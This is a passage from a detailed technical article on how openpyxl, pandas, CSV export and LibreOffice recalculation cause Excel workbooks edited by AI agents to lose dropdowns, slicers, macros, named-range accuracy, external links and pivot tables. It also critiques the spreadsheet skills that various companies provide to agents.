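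Copying the whole sheet, as Maurer suggested, is harder than it sounds. A script can change any sheet after openpyxl loads the workbook, so openpyxl would have to keep the original XML of every sheet and track changes. The cells in that XML also refer by number to the workbook's shared text and styles, which openpyxl rebuilds when it saves. If it copied an old sheet into the new file without adjusting these numbers, a cell that used to contain "Travel" could show some other word.

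It would be easier to rebuild the sheet as openpyxl does now and add the old extension list at the end. This should work for the budget's dropdown, because the rule contains only cell ranges and a sheet name. It should also work for a conditional format like the one in Donkers' report, because Excel wrote the red font colour into the extension's rule itself. In the original form, such a rule refers to its format by a number, which openpyxl may change on saving.

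The script could still break the dropdown by renaming the `Lists` sheet or moving its rows. But ordinary formulas already carry the same risk, because openpyxl does not adjust them when a script inserts rows.

Slicers are harder to preserve than dropdowns, even on a sheet that nobody edited. The worksheet's extension contains only a relationship ID that points to the slicer, and openpyxl assigns new IDs when it saves. The slicer also depends on a slicer cache, which the workbook part lists in a separate extension. According to Microsoft's specification, the cache is connected to a pivot table or an ordinary table. If openpyxl copied only the worksheet entry, the reference would be broken and Excel would probably offer to repair the file. To keep the slicer, openpyxl would have to preserve all of these parts and the relationships between them. Timelines have a similar structure. Clark's view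 that this needs a volunteer or a contract is therefore much more convincing for slicers than for dropdowns.

At least one other library, excelize for the Go programming language, does handle dropdowns in extension lists. Previously, its function for deleting a dropdown could stop without deleting anything if the rule was in an extension list, because the library had not fully parsed the rule. DengY11 (2025) submitted a correction in *Fix*, and the project accepted it a day later, in May 2025, about fifteen years after Excel began writing dropdowns in this form.

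## Macros, named ranges and links to other workbooks

Saving `budget.xlsm` with openpyxl removes the macro and the button that runs it unless the agent's script loads the workbook with `keep_vba` turned on. This option is off by default (VBA is the language of Excel macros). Another option, `keep_links`, preserves links to other files and is on by default, but the budget's link to last year's file can still disappear if a second program recalculates the workbook afterwards. Openpyxl always writes named ranges back unchanged, so they will be wrong if the script has moved the cells they refer to.

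### What keep_vba copies

With `keep_vba` on, openpyxl keeps a copy of every file from the original archive in memory, but this doesn't let a script read or change the macros. openpyxl's reference documentation describes the option as preserving VBA content and adds that "this does NOT mean you can use it".

When the script saves, openpyxl first generates its own parts. It then adds the files from the copy whose names match a short list of patterns.

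| Files in the old archive | What they contain |
|---|---|
| Names that begin with `xl/vba` | The macro code |
| `vmlDrawing` and one digit, in `xl/drawings` | Buttons and comment boxes, in an older drawing format called VML |
| `xl/ctrlProps` | Settings of form controls, such as the cell that a checkbox changes |
| `xl/activeX` | ActiveX controls, a more programmable kind of button or box |
| `customUI` | Buttons that the author added to Excel's ribbon |
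| `.emf` files in `xl/media` | Pictures in a Windows vector format |

The macro code is a single binary file, `xl/vbaProject.bin`, so openpyxl writes it to the new workbook unchanged. It also creates the relationship that links the workbook part to this file. The copy also contains the budget's slicer files, but their names match none of the patterns, so openpyxl doesn't write them to the new workbook.

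A digital signature on the macro probably stops working. openpyxl copies the signature file because its name also begins with `xl/vba`, but Excel finds that file through a relationship stored in `xl/_rels`, a folder that openpyxl's patterns don't cover. If the department's computers run only signed macros, Excel would then block the macro even though its code is intact.

The attached copy also affects the content type openpyxl gives the file, which marks it as an ordinary workbook or a macro workbook. openpyxl chooses the macro type only if the copy exists. If a script loads `budget.xlsm` with the default settings and saves it under the same name, the new file has the extension of a macro workbook but the content type of an ordinary one. Excel requires the two to match, according to a comment in the code, but openpyxl doesn't enforce this, so Excel refuses to open the file.

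An agent that learns of the error could easily make things worse by renaming the file to `budget.xlsx`. Excel would then open it and show the new March figure, but no error would indicate that the macro was gone.

Switching `keep_vba` on for every file isn't safe either. If the workbook never had macros, openpyxl still gives it the macro content type and a relationship to a `vbaProject.bin` that doesn't exist. In *Reopen failed after saving workboot open with keep_vba=True*, megavolts describes a script that loaded an ordinary .xlsx file with the option on and saved it. openpyxl then couldn't load the saved file because the part with the shared text was missing. The report dates from when the project was hosted on Bitbucket, so the fault may have been fixed since.

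So neither setting works well for an .xlsx form that has checkboxes but no macros. With the option off, openpyxl discards the sheet's link to its VML drawing, and the checkboxes disappear. Cell comments use the same kind of drawing but survive because openpyxl draws new boxes for them. Turning the option on preserves the link but gives the file the wrong content type for its extension. fastpyxl, a library whose code for writing files is nearly identical, avoids this mismatch by choosing the content type from the file name.

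### The sheets that lost their radio buttons

Buttons are harder to keep than the macros they run because Excel stores each button in several parts of the workbook file. The VML drawing holds the button's appearance and the name of its macro, another file holds its settings, and an element in the worksheet part connects them. In 2015 openpyxl kept a macro but lost this connection. *Scripting button using openpyxl* (Bovey, 2015) traced the fault to the function that reads a sheet's link to its VML drawing and provided a replacement.

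Yee (2018), in *Saved .xslm file must be repaired to open*, describes using openpyxl 2.5.5 with `keep_vba` on to fill in protected workbooks from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Many of the sheets had radio buttons. When Yee opened the saved file, Excel 2013 offered to repair it and then listed the drawings it had removed. Half of the sheets, including tab (b), still had their radio buttons, but the other half, including tab (j), had lost them.

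Clark could open both files in Excel 2016 for Mac without an error, and suspected the control properties, the separate settings files, which openpyxl did not support. Yee objected that the radio buttons were the same type on every sheet, so missing support for that type couldn't explain why some survived. Clark then described openpyxl's handling of VBA as "best try", without a guarantee, and said it depends heavily on the structure of the original archive, which openpyxl may change.

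The objection is a good one, and the code suggests an answer that nobody in the thread mentions. In version 2.5, openpyxl selects VML drawings with a pattern that accepts only one digit, so it matches `vmlDrawing9.vml` but not `vmlDrawing10.vml`. openpyxl still records which drawing belongs to which sheet when it reads the workbook, and still creates a relationship to that drawing when it writes the workbook. A sheet with drawing 10 would therefore refer to a file missing from the archive, and Excel would repair the workbook by removing the drawing.

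This would explain why identical buttons fared differently. The tab names also fit if every tab from (a) onwards has one such drawing, because tab (j) would then have the tenth. Without the file, this is still a guess.

Under the same code, a cell comment could preserve the buttons on its sheet. When a sheet has comments, openpyxl fetches the old VML drawing from the copy, adds the comment boxes and writes the drawing under its old name, whatever its number. So a tenth sheet with a comment should keep its radio buttons while an eleventh sheet without one loses them, and a user is unlikely to work out why from the results.

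The one-digit pattern is still in openpyxl 3.1. The fastpyxl version differs by one character and accepts a number of any length. Drawings are numbered, and ordinary comments also take numbers, so a workbook with only a few buttons can reach ten.

openpyxl can lose ActiveX controls even when it keeps the VBA code. In April 2024 Markus Schmid reported in Yee's thread that this had happened to a button in a template. openpyxl copies the files in `xl/activeX` but creates no relationship from the sheets to them, which is probably why the button disappeared. Clark suggested trying the unreleased 3.2 branch but made no promises.

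The budget has few sheets and an ordinary form button, so the macro and the button should both survive if the agent switches `keep_vba` on. *XLSX*, a spreadsheet skill from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a warning that an .xlsm file loses its macros unless the script passes `keep_vba=True`. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an AI agent loads for a kind of task. An agent that follows this warning will still lose buttons in a workbook like Yee's.

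### Named ranges after a row insertion

If an agent changes only the March travel figure, the named range `TravelTotal` is preserved, because openpyxl loads the name and its address and writes both back when it saves. But openpyxl doesn't update the address when the agent inserts a row, so the name can end up pointing to the wrong cells.

When somebody inserts a row in Excel, Excel adjusts every name, formula and chart that refers to cells further down. Scripts have been able to insert and delete rows with openpyxl since January 2018, but the library doesn't make these adjustments, according to openpyxl's *Inserting and deleting rows and columns, moving ranges of cells*. The developers consider them out of scope for a library that manages a file format and leave them to whoever writes the script. The same page warns that names keep their old addresses when a script moves a block of cells.

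Suppose the budget has another sheet that lists travel spending by month. Cell B1 holds the heading "Amount", and B2 to B13 hold the figures for January to December, which are 1,000 for each month up to November and 3,000 for December. A name, `TravelByMonth`, refers to B2:B13, and a formula on the main sheet adds up the year with `=SUM(TravelByMonth)`. Somebody then asks the agent to put a title above the table, so its script inserts one row at the top.

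| | Cells with the twelve figures | `TravelByMonth` refers to | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | B2:B13 | B2:B13 | 14,000 |
| Row inserted in Excel | B3:B14 | B3:B14 | 14,000 |
| Row inserted with openpyxl | B3:B14 | B2:B13 | 11,000 |

After the openpyxl edit, the name covers the heading and the first eleven months. `SUM` ignores the heading because it is text, and December is missing from the total. Excel shows no error because the name is valid and the formula returns a number, so the department would have to notice that its reported travel spending had fallen by 3,000.

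Dropdowns that take their options from a named range should survive the save, but they have the same problem. If the range is A2:A4, with a heading in A1 and cost centres below it, and a script inserts a row above the heading, the dropdown will offer the heading as its first option and leave out the last cost centre.

In the July 2025 thread *How can I insert rows in Excel using openpyxl and ensure formulas*, Parth Shukla had too many linked formulas to correct by hand. Clark answered that a user in this position needs to build a "dependency graph", a record of which formulas depend on which cells. That is a lot to expect of a script that only adds a title. Agents have still been encouraged to insert rows with openpyxl, because the editing example in an earlier version of Anthropic's skill, as Mintlify reproduces it, calls `insert_rows(2)` with no warning beside it. Nous Research gives its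 Hermes agent a separate script that takes references into account when it inserts or deletes rows.

Some names also break when a script moves nothing. Excel can restrict a name to one sheet, and it stores that sheet's number with the name. According to the openpyxl release notes, version 3.1.1 (February 2023) fixed a bug that left out these names. Jones (2026) found in *Problem with saving sheet scoped defined names* that the number can still be wrong in workbooks with a chart sheet.

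This happens because Excel includes chart sheets when it numbers the sheets in a workbook, while openpyxl counts only worksheets when it writes the restricted names. In a workbook with a summary, then a chart sheet, then a travel sheet, Excel numbers the sheets 0, 1 and 2, but openpyxl gives the names on the travel sheet the number 1, which belongs to the chart sheet. A formula on the travel sheet that uses such a name would then probably fail to find it. The same loop assigns the numbers for print areas and for rows that repeat on every printed page, so these should be wrong as well.

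Excel itself can also remove a name. When Excel 2013 repaired the old template that Matt had edited with openpyxl, it reported removing a named range from `xl/workbook.xml` along with the missing dropdowns. Matt cared only about the dropdowns, so we can't tell from the thread which name it was. It may have been a print setting, because Excel stores print areas and print titles as names too. Matt wrote in October 2016, and openpyxl began removing broken definitions of both in version 2.4.1, released that November. But the same release also fixed a bug that corrupted files with external links, and the template contained links to external data, so either fault could have caused the repair.

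### How a link disappears in two steps

One formula in the budget takes last year's travel figure from another file. Excel shows that file's name in the formula, but the XML has a number instead, as in `[1]Main!$B$20`. The `[1]` refers to the first entry in the workbook's list of external references, which points to an external-link part containing the other file's location and a stored copy of its values. The budget therefore stores the travel figure twice, as the cached value beside the formula and in the external-link part.

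The developers of openpyxl added the `keep_links` option in September 2016. By default, openpyxl writes each external-link part and its relationship into the new file. The stored copies can be large, according to the release notes, so some users may want to leave them out. If a script turns the option off, openpyxl writes no external-link parts, but the formula still contains `[1]`, which then refers to an entry that doesn't exist.

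The link can still disappear after that, as Anthropic explains in the skill. openpyxl loads either a workbook's formulas or their cached values, never both. A script that will save the file must load the formulas, so the saved cells have no cached values. Programs that read only stored values, such as pandas, read those cells as empty. Anthropic therefore requires the agent to run a script named `recalc.py` after editing a workbook with formulas. The script uses LibreOffice to compute every formula and rewrite the file in place.

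This works for most formulas, but LibreOffice needs last year's file to compute the budget's link formula, and that file is rarely on the agent's machine. Suppose last year's figure was 48,200.

| Stage | Value in the cell | External links |
|---|---|---|
| Excel's original | 48,200 | Present |
| After openpyxl saves | None | Present |
| After LibreOffice recalculates | `#NAME?` | All deleted |

This loss occurs only when openpyxl saves the workbook and LibreOffice then processes it. Saving with openpyxl keeps the link and removes only the formula's cached value. If the original went directly to LibreOffice, the cell would keep that value. According to Anthropic, LibreOffice fails to resolve the reference only because the cached value is missing, and it then writes the error and deletes every link in the workbook, including links in formulas the agent never touched.

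This is why `recalc.py` refuses to run on a workbook in the middle state. Otherwise, a routine check would destroy the links before the agent had a chance to fetch the missing values. Anthropic tells agents to copy the values of such cells from the original workbook before saving over it.

An agent that has already overwritten the original may still be able to recover the value from the workbook's external-link part. According to the openpyxl tutorial, the `keep_links` option preserves data cached from external workbooks, and the writing code confirms this. So 48,200 should still be there after the first step, and a script could read it. Excel should also be able to use it to fill the cell when somebody opens the file. Anthropic's description of the cell's cached value as "the only thing holding its data" therefore seems too strong. By Anthropic's account, LibreOffice does not use the external-link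 copy to restore the cell, and that copy is also gone after the recalculation.

The agent can use `--force` to make the script recalculate the workbook anyway, but the linked cells then show `#NAME?` and the external links are gone. This is reasonable if nobody uses the linked file any more, or if the agent is working on a throwaway copy. It would be a bad choice for the budget, because the other formulas would get fresh values but the workbook would lose last year's figure and the result of any formula that depends on it.

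The agent could instead write 48,200 into the cell as a plain number and then recalculate. This replaces the link with a fixed value, so a later correction in last year's file would not reach the budget. Breaking a link in Excel has the same effect, and Microsoft's *External links found* recommends it if you want to remove a link "but keep the calculated values". The forced recalculation, by contrast, removes both the link and the value. The agent could also avoid LibreOffice by leaving the formulas for Excel to compute.

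Recalculating in LibreOffice also puts the rest of the file through a second round trip, because LibreOffice writes the workbook from its own object model. A macro button that openpyxl has kept must therefore survive LibreOffice as well, and for years it was doubtful that it would. A developer commenting on a LibreOffice bug report found that Excel could load the buttons in files exported by a development version of 7.6, but the buttons had no labels. Justin Luth then corrected the labels for the 7.6 release. In a related report, a LibreOffice tester saved a spreadsheet several times after the fix and found that its macro button still worked but was no longer green.

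## Rebuilding a workbook through pandas or CSV

An agent using openpyxl loads the old workbook and writes back whatever the library has objects for, whereas one using pandas usually creates a new workbook and writes a table of values into it. That table never contained the budget's chart, dropdown or macro, so the improvements in openpyxl since 2018 don't help preserve them.

Programmers lost sheets through pandas long before chatbots could edit files. In November 2013, a Stack Overflow user called BP_ asked about using pandas to add a sheet called "Main" to a workbook with several tabs. The new sheet was fine, but all the other tabs were gone.

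Ten years later, people who had never written Python could get the same result from a chatbot. In March 2023 OpenAI announced Code Interpreter, an experimental version of ChatGPT that could run Python. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, users could upload files and download the results, and early user studies found the tool especially useful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files between formats. OpenAI began giving it to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 6 July 2023, according to the company's *ChatGPT release notes*. By then the suggested uses included "edit files".

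Chatbots still work this way. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* describes a Python notebook that can display pandas tables, and advises users to upload sheets with column names in the first row and one record per row. The French AI company Mistral says in *Analyze data* that its chatbot runs pandas on uploaded data.

Pandas is a sensible choice for analysis because reading a file with it doesn't change the file. The trouble starts when a user who has asked about travel spending then says "now change March to 1,400 and give me the file back". The figures are already in a pandas table, and one more line of code writes that table to an Excel file.

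### Reading a table and writing a new file

For the budget, the whole edit could look like this:

```python
df = pd.read_excel("budget.xlsm")
df.loc[df["Item"] == "Travel", "Mar"] = 1400
df.to_excel("budget.xlsx", index=False)
```

The first line reads only the first sheet, which is the default according to the pandas documentation. It produces a DataFrame, a table with column names, row labels and values. In the copy of the pandas code hosted by the package service Gemfury (*pandas / io / excel / _openpyxl.py*), pandas opens the workbook through openpyxl with the `data_only` option on. With that option, openpyxl returns only a formula's cached value, so the formula never reaches the DataFrame.

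The third line creates an empty workbook, adds a sheet named `Sheet1` and fills in the cells, without referring back to `budget.xlsm`. The pandas developers plan to replace openpyxl with calamine as the default library for reading .xlsx files, but a DataFrame still won't hold charts.

| In the budget | After the three lines above |
|---|---|
| March travel figure | Changed as requested |
| Formulas on the main sheet | Flattened |
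| Link to last year's file | Flattened to last year's figure |
| Column chart | Dropped |
| Cost-centre dropdown | Dropped; the chosen cost centres stay as text |
| Conditional format | Dropped; "over budget" stays, without the red |
| Macro and button | Dropped |
| `TravelTotal` | Dropped |
| Pivot table, slicer and list of cost centres | Dropped along with their sheets |

Flattened formulas usually show correct numbers at first, but in this case the total is wrong immediately. In the travel figures from the row-insertion example, each month up to November is 1,000, December is 3,000 and the total is 14,000. Changing March to 1,400 should raise the total to 14,400. pandas read the total before the edit, so the new file still shows 14,000.

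If openpyxl was the last program to save the workbook, pandas finds no cached values, and the new file has neither the formulas nor their results.

The file name in the third line also matters because `to_excel` overwrites an existing file without warning. If the agent writes to `budget.xlsm`, it destroys the original, and Excel will refuse to open the replacement because its content type doesn't match the extension. Writing to `budget.xlsx` at least leaves the original beside the new file. If the original had been an .xlsx file with the same name, the agent would have replaced it with a new file that opens normally.

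A more careful script can read every worksheet by passing `sheet_name=None`, then write them all back under their old names. This preserves the list of cost centres and the figures on the other sheets, but only as values. If the department had hidden the list, it would probably be visible afterwards, because the new sheets don't keep that setting either.

### Append mode

pandas can also write into an existing workbook. The script creates an `ExcelWriter`, the object that handles the output file, in append mode (`mode="a"`). pandas then loads the entire workbook with openpyxl, formulas included, and saves it with openpyxl at the end. Sheets that the script doesn't write to come out as they would from any openpyxl save, so the slicer still disappears.

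The mode has to be set explicitly because, according to the pandas documentation, just creating the writer in the default write mode overwrites any file of the same name.

The current pandas documentation for `ExcelWriter` warns that append mode rewrites the whole file and that content the engine cannot represent, such as macros, charts and images, "is silently lost". This is right about macros by default but overstates the loss of charts and images, most of which openpyxl has kept since 2018. The warning doesn't mention dropdowns fed from another sheet, which openpyxl does lose. It seems to be recent, since an earlier copy of the page lacks it.

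To keep macros, a script has to pass `keep_vba` through pandas to openpyxl. The pandas documentation shows how to do this, but its example file ends in .xlsx. An agent that copied the example unchanged would save a macro-enabled workbook with an .xlsx extension.

Append mode can also remove formatting within a cell, a loss that is easier to overlook in a budget than in a laboratory workbook. In *Extended Reading Capability of Excel Files*, Steinhagen describes writing a pandas table into a workbook whose headers used subscripts and superscripts for engineering parameters. Afterwards, all the headers were in plain text. Since version 3.1, openpyxl can keep mixed formatting within a cell, but only if the script sets `rich_text=True`.

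The `if_sheet_exists` option controls what happens when the workbook already has a sheet with the name the script is writing to. The default, `error`, stops the script with an error message. However, the documentation recommends using the writer in a `with` block, which closes the writer even after an error, and it describes closing as a synonym for saving. The workbook therefore probably goes through a full openpyxl save even though the script failed before writing any cells.

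The `new` option leaves the old sheet unchanged and writes the table to an extra sheet, perhaps `Main1`. The chart on `Main` would then still show the old March figure, and the corrected figure would be on a sheet that no formula uses.

### Replacing a sheet or writing over it

An agent that gets the error is likely to try `replace` next. According to the documentation, this option deletes the sheet's contents before writing to it, but the code in Gemfury's copy deletes the sheet itself and creates an empty one with the same name in the same position. Deleting the sheet removes its charts, images and pivot tables, which openpyxl attaches to the sheet object when it loads a workbook. It also removes the column widths, comments, dropdowns and conditional formats. The macro button is lost too, even if `keep_vba` has preserved the macro.

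References from other sheets survive surprisingly well. Deleting a sheet in Excel turns formulas that refer to it into `#REF!` errors. openpyxl removes the sheet without rewriting anything elsewhere, so a formula such as `=Main!O5` keeps its text and refers to the new `Main` sheet when Excel opens the file.

| Elsewhere in the workbook | After a script replaces `Main` |
|---|---|
| Formulas and charts that use `Main` | Still work if every value is at its old address |
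| Names for the whole workbook, such as `TravelTotal` | The same |
| Names that apply only to `Main`, and its print area | Dropped with the old sheet |
| Dropdowns and conditional formats that use `Main` through a name | Still work if the values have not moved |
| Pivot table based on a range of cells in `Main` | Can refresh from the new values |
| Pivot table based on an Excel table in `Main` | Cannot refresh, because the table object is gone |

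These predictions come from the code and depend on the values staying in their original cells. By default, `to_excel` moves the values one column to the right because it writes the DataFrame's row labels, usually the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, in column A.

Say the budget's months are in columns C to N and the year's total is in column O, so that `TravelTotal` refers to O5. After a replacement with the default settings, O5 holds the December figure. Every formula that uses `TravelTotal` now gets 3,000 instead of 14,000, and Excel shows no error. Setting `index=False` prevents this.

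The `overlay` option keeps the old sheet and writes into its cells. This preserves the column chart, the column widths and the dropdowns that openpyxl can represent. But if the script writes the whole DataFrame back, it replaces all the formulas in that area with values, including the outdated total. Pandas also doesn't clear the sheet first, so if the new table is shorter, the last rows of the old one remain below it.

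Overlay works much better if the DataFrame contains only the new figure:

```python
with pd.ExcelWriter("budget.xlsm", engine="openpyxl", mode="a",
                    if_sheet_exists="overlay",
                    engine_kwargs={"keep_vba": True}) as writer:
    pd.DataFrame([[1400]]).to_excel(
        writer, sheet_name="Main", startrow=4, startcol=4,
        index=False, header=False)
```

pandas counts rows and columns from zero here, so this changes cell E5, March travel, and no other cell. The formula for the total survives, and Excel can compute 14,400. The result is the same as loading the workbook with openpyxl and assigning one value, with the same losses, so there is little reason to involve pandas at all.

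### Pivot tables that stop refreshing

A pivot table turns into static cells whenever pandas reads its sheet and writes the values to a new one. Suppose the budget's pivot table shows travel of 9,000 for Research and 5,000 for Sales. In the worksheet part, the Sales total is an ordinary cell:

```xml
<c r="B3"><v>5000</v></c>
```

After the rebuild, the cell looks much the same, but the workbook has lost the pivot table definition, the sheet's relationship to it, and the pivot cache. If someone adds a Sales trip for 400 to the source rows, the original workbook shows 5,400 after a refresh. The rebuilt one stays at 5,000 because it has no pivot table for Excel to refresh.

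pandas also gets only what the pivot table was showing at the last save. If a colleague had used the slicer to filter for Research, the Sales total isn't in the cells and won't be in the new file. The source rows may still be on another sheet, but some people delete them to keep a workbook small and rely on the pivot cache. In that case the rebuild destroys the only copy of the details in the file.

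A pivot table survives an overlay write to its sheet, but the next refresh overwrites whatever the agent wrote into the table.

### Going through CSV

A CSV file can hold even less than a DataFrame written to Excel, because CSV can't store a second sheet. An agent may still choose CSV because it is plain text, which a language model can read and edit directly.

A workbook loses features when the agent converts an edited CSV file back and saves it under the original workbook's name. Exporting to CSV does no harm while the original still exists.

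Microsoft's *Excel formatting and features that are not transferred to other file formats* has a short entry for CSV. Excel saves only the text and values of the active worksheet, as the cells display them, and "all formatting, graphics, objects, and other worksheet contents are lost". The entries for DIF and SYLK, two older exchange formats, are more specific. Both formats lose:

- embedded charts, graphics and other objects
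- form controls and macro code
- data validation and conditional formatting
- hyperlinks
- all pivot table data outside the current view

CSV loses all of these too. It also loses formulas, which DIF and SYLK can store, unless the sheet is displaying formulas instead of their results.

Excel exports values to CSV as the cells display them, which can also lose precision. If a cell contains 1,399.60 and its format hides the decimals, Excel exports 1,400. pandas would write the stored number, so the two programs can produce different CSV files from the same sheet.

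Excel does not always warn people who save a workbook as CSV. It used to show the message "Some features in your workbook might be lost if you save as CSV." According to Jelen (2019), in *Excel 2019*, people who export such files hundreds of times a day were tired of the message, and Microsoft stopped showing it to Office 365 subscribers in 2017. Excel also has an option for a "Possible Data Loss" warning, but XZhu_339 (2021), in *Show data loss warning when editing comma delimited files option doesn't work*, had switched it on, got no warning on a Mac and lost hours of work.

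In *csv only allows one tab to be saved*, Lai (2026) reported losing several new tabs after closing a CSV file and didn't remember seeing a warning. Excel had let Lai add the tabs because it keeps a full workbook in memory until it saves. Microsoft's help pages do explain the risk, and *Save a workbook to text format (.txt or .csv)* puts a caution about formatting above the instructions.

Excel's warning doesn't appear when a script writes the file, because Excel isn't running. pandas writes a CSV file or a new workbook without comparing it to the old one, so it gives no warning of its own. At most, openpyxl prints a warning about unsupported extensions when pandas reads the budget, but that warning doesn't cover the chart, the macro or the sheets that pandas didn't load.

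## What AI agents were told about these libraries in 2025 and 2026

An agent that edits the budget with pandas or openpyxl usually can't use Excel instead, because chatbots run their code in a container, an isolated environment that normally runs Linux, and Microsoft doesn't make Excel for Linux. The container does have Python libraries, and since late 2025 many agents also have a skill that recommends them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills*, from October 2025, gives working with Excel as an example of their use. Anthropic explains in its developer documentation that its spreadsheet skill runs in the same container as the agent's code. Simon Willison, a software developer, got a copy of the skill in October 2025 by asking Claude for a zip archive of its skills folder.

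The instructions reflect what is installed in the agent's environment. Anthropic tells agents that openpyxl and pandas are already installed and can be imported directly. LibreOffice is also installed, mainly to recalculate formulas. When Nous Research adapted Anthropic's finance skills for its own agent in *excel-author*, it kept openpyxl but left out the branches for Office-JS, Microsoft's interface for code that runs inside Excel.

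Some agents edit the file directly even when a spreadsheet program is open on the screen. In *HybridCUA*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to operate a desktop with mouse clicks and shell commands. It scored 53.6% on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and averaged 14 steps per task. The same base model, trained to use only clicks, scored 50.4% and averaged 22 steps. The model trained on both did about 86% of its content editing through commands. For LibreOffice's spreadsheet program, the instructions used to create the model's training examples were to edit the saved file with openpyxl, re-read it and stop.

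### Anthropic's skill before and after its revision

The earlier text of Anthropic's *xlsx skill*, which the Playbooks directory still showed in March 2026, recommended pandas for data analysis and openpyxl for "complex formatting, formulas, and Excel-specific features". Its editing example loaded `existing.xlsx`, changed a cell, inserted a row, deleted a column and saved the result as `modified.xlsx`. According to a comment in the code, the example used openpyxl to preserve formulas and formatting.

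The text required an agent updating a template to study its format, style and conventions and match them exactly. But it warned only about losing formulas, which disappear if a script loads a workbook with `data_only=True` and then saves it. It listed .xlsm among the file types the skill was for but didn't mention `keep_vba`. An agent that followed the example with `budget.xlsm` would have produced a `modified.xlsx` that opened normally but contained no macros.

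Around May 2026, another directory listed a version of Anthropic's text with the same layout and a new rule about professional fonts. By October, directories such as Smithery had a rewritten version with a list of openpyxl "gotchas". Anthropic probably rewrote the skill between May and October, although directories can lag behind the original. Some applications may still use the old text, because developers can request a skill by its version date.

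The rewritten text added several things that matter for existing workbooks:

- a macro workbook needs `keep_vba=True`
- a link to another file can disappear when LibreOffice recalculates what openpyxl has saved
- in a merged range, a script can write only to the top-left cell
- an agent should find the cells meant for input, write only there and leave every existing formula untouched

The skill no longer includes the example that inserted a row. Anthropic did not replace it with a warning, so an agent that inserts rows anyway won't learn from the skill that named ranges keep their old cell references.

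The later text mentions only two of the features the budget would lose, the macro and the external link. It omits the slicer, the cost-centre dropdown, conditional formats in extension lists, text boxes, and the parts of a chart that openpyxl fails to rebuild. It also recommends `to_excel` for moving data in bulk without saying that it creates a new workbook.

A warning about dropdowns is needed more than the line Anthropic included about `keep_vba`. openpyxl's own tutorial covers `keep_vba`, so a model has probably learned about it already. The tutorial warns only about shapes, so even a model that had memorized it would not have learned that dropdowns can disappear. There is still a reasonable case for leaving such things out, since a skill takes up space in the agent's context and a current model has probably seen plenty of openpyxl code in training. An *xlsx* skill on skills.sh, another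 directory, even opens with a statement that the agent already knows both libraries.

The text of a skill also doesn't show what the agent actually does. In the introduction to its public collection, *Skills*, Anthropic describes the document skills as the ones behind Claude's own file features, but cautions that Claude's behaviour may differ. Nothing in the skill would prompt Claude to check for slicers, but it could do so anyway.

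### Other skills, and where they are wrong

The skill that assumes prior knowledge of the libraries also has the most useful list of losses. According to that list, openpyxl keeps charts, images, comments, data validation and conditional formatting, but drops shapes, text boxes, slicers and form controls. Under the skill's instructions, an agent should check for the features openpyxl drops before it edits, and must not use pandas to edit any workbook that someone will keep using.

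Most of that advice is right for openpyxl 3.1, but it is wrong about the two features that look safest, data validation and conditional formatting. openpyxl keeps them only when they are stored in the file format's original elements, and the budget's dropdown is stored in an extension list. An agent following the advice would find the slicer and might choose another method because of it, which would save the dropdown by luck. In a workbook with the same dropdown but no slicer, the agent would use openpyxl and lose the dropdown. The advice also overstates the loss of form controls, since openpyxl preserves many of them when `keep_vba` is set.

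Nous Research makes the opposite claim about charts in the spreadsheet skill for its Hermes agent. According to the skill's list of pitfalls, openpyxl removes charts and images on loading, so an agent should add the charts again after editing or avoid re-saving such files. The library did remove charts until January 2018 and images until August 2018. An agent that follows the skill's advice today and adds the column chart again would leave the budget with two, one on top of the other. Other parts of the skill are written as if charts survive. Its script for inserting rows comes with a warning that it can't move chart anchors, which would hardly matter if the charts were already gone.

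Other skills contain promises instead of pitfalls:

- In a less popular *xlsx* skill, also on skills.sh, the summary offers editing that preserves "formulas, formatting, and charts".
- skills.sh's *Excel / XLSX* recommends openpyxl when "workbook preservation" matters. Compared with pandas this is good advice, but openpyxl preserves less than the phrase suggests.
- skills.sh's *xlsx editor* has "Preserve, Don't Replace" among its principles and requires an inventory of the file before any edit. The code for the inventory begins by loading the workbook with openpyxl. Whatever openpyxl can't represent is missing from that inventory, so the agent has no way of knowing that it should protect the slicer.

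Instructions about pivot tables disagree even more. Kortix, a company that offers a platform for AI agents, says in its skill that openpyxl can't create them, and supplies a script that creates them through LibreOffice. Kortix also says that existing pivot tables survive later edits with openpyxl. That matches the library's code since 2018, apart from bugs in particular versions. By contrast, BenchFlow's *Skillsbench xlsx*, written for a benchmark task about sales data, lists creating pivot tables with openpyxl among its uses. openpyxl has no simple command for creating a pivot table, but a script could, with more effort, build one by filling in the library's Python classes for the definition and cache.

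Chen and colleagues tell the agent that produces their training examples to compute the summary in Python and write it to a static sheet "when only the aggregated values are required", and to use LibreOffice's programming interface when a real pivot table is needed. A static summary is enough for someone who wants one number for an email, but a user who asks for a summary by cost centre may well expect to filter it next month. An agent that interprets the condition too broadly will give that user static values instead of a pivot table.

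The same skill tells the agent to write computed numbers instead of formulas, because openpyxl stores a formula without its result. Anthropic requires formulas, so that the sheet recalculates when its inputs change. Anthropic is right for a workbook that people will keep using, since a typed total of 14,400 would be wrong after the next correction to April's figures.

A larger model followed the instructions from Chen and colleagues, and its successful runs, without those instructions, became part of the training data for the smaller model. The smaller model can pick up a habit this way, such as writing plain numbers, and the cause won't appear in its prompt.

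Skills written for one company's agent can also be used by another's. OpenAI added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex, in December 2025 (Willison, 2025). A mistake about openpyxl in a skill can therefore reach agents the skill wasn't written for.

### One user's account of Claude Cowork

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic product that lets Claude work on files on a user's computer. A forum member called tommyguy used it to update several financial workbooks and posted a long list of precautions, *Using Claude Cowork with Excel*. The list is useful because tommyguy had to deal with the results, but it is one person's experience, and most entries describe what "may" or "can" happen, so it is hard to tell which losses tommyguy saw.

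The account is right that Cowork edited a copy of the workbook with openpyxl, not Excel, and that named ranges stayed at their old addresses when Cowork inserted rows. But several of its explanations don't match openpyxl's code, and some would lead a careful user to take the wrong precaution.

| In tommyguy's account | By openpyxl's code and documentation |
|---|---|
| A chart may lose its data series if Cowork writes into its source range | Writing to a cell doesn't touch the chart. Any damage comes from loading and saving, whichever cells change |
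| Dropdowns are at risk in the cells that Cowork writes to | Dropdowns in extension lists disappear from every sheet, including sheets that nobody edited |
| Complex conditional formats are at risk, especially those with formulas | The storage form decides. Rules with formulas survive in the original form, while a simple "starting with" rule can disappear |
| openpyxl sees only a pivot table's cached data | It has read and written the pivot table's definition as well since version 2.5 |
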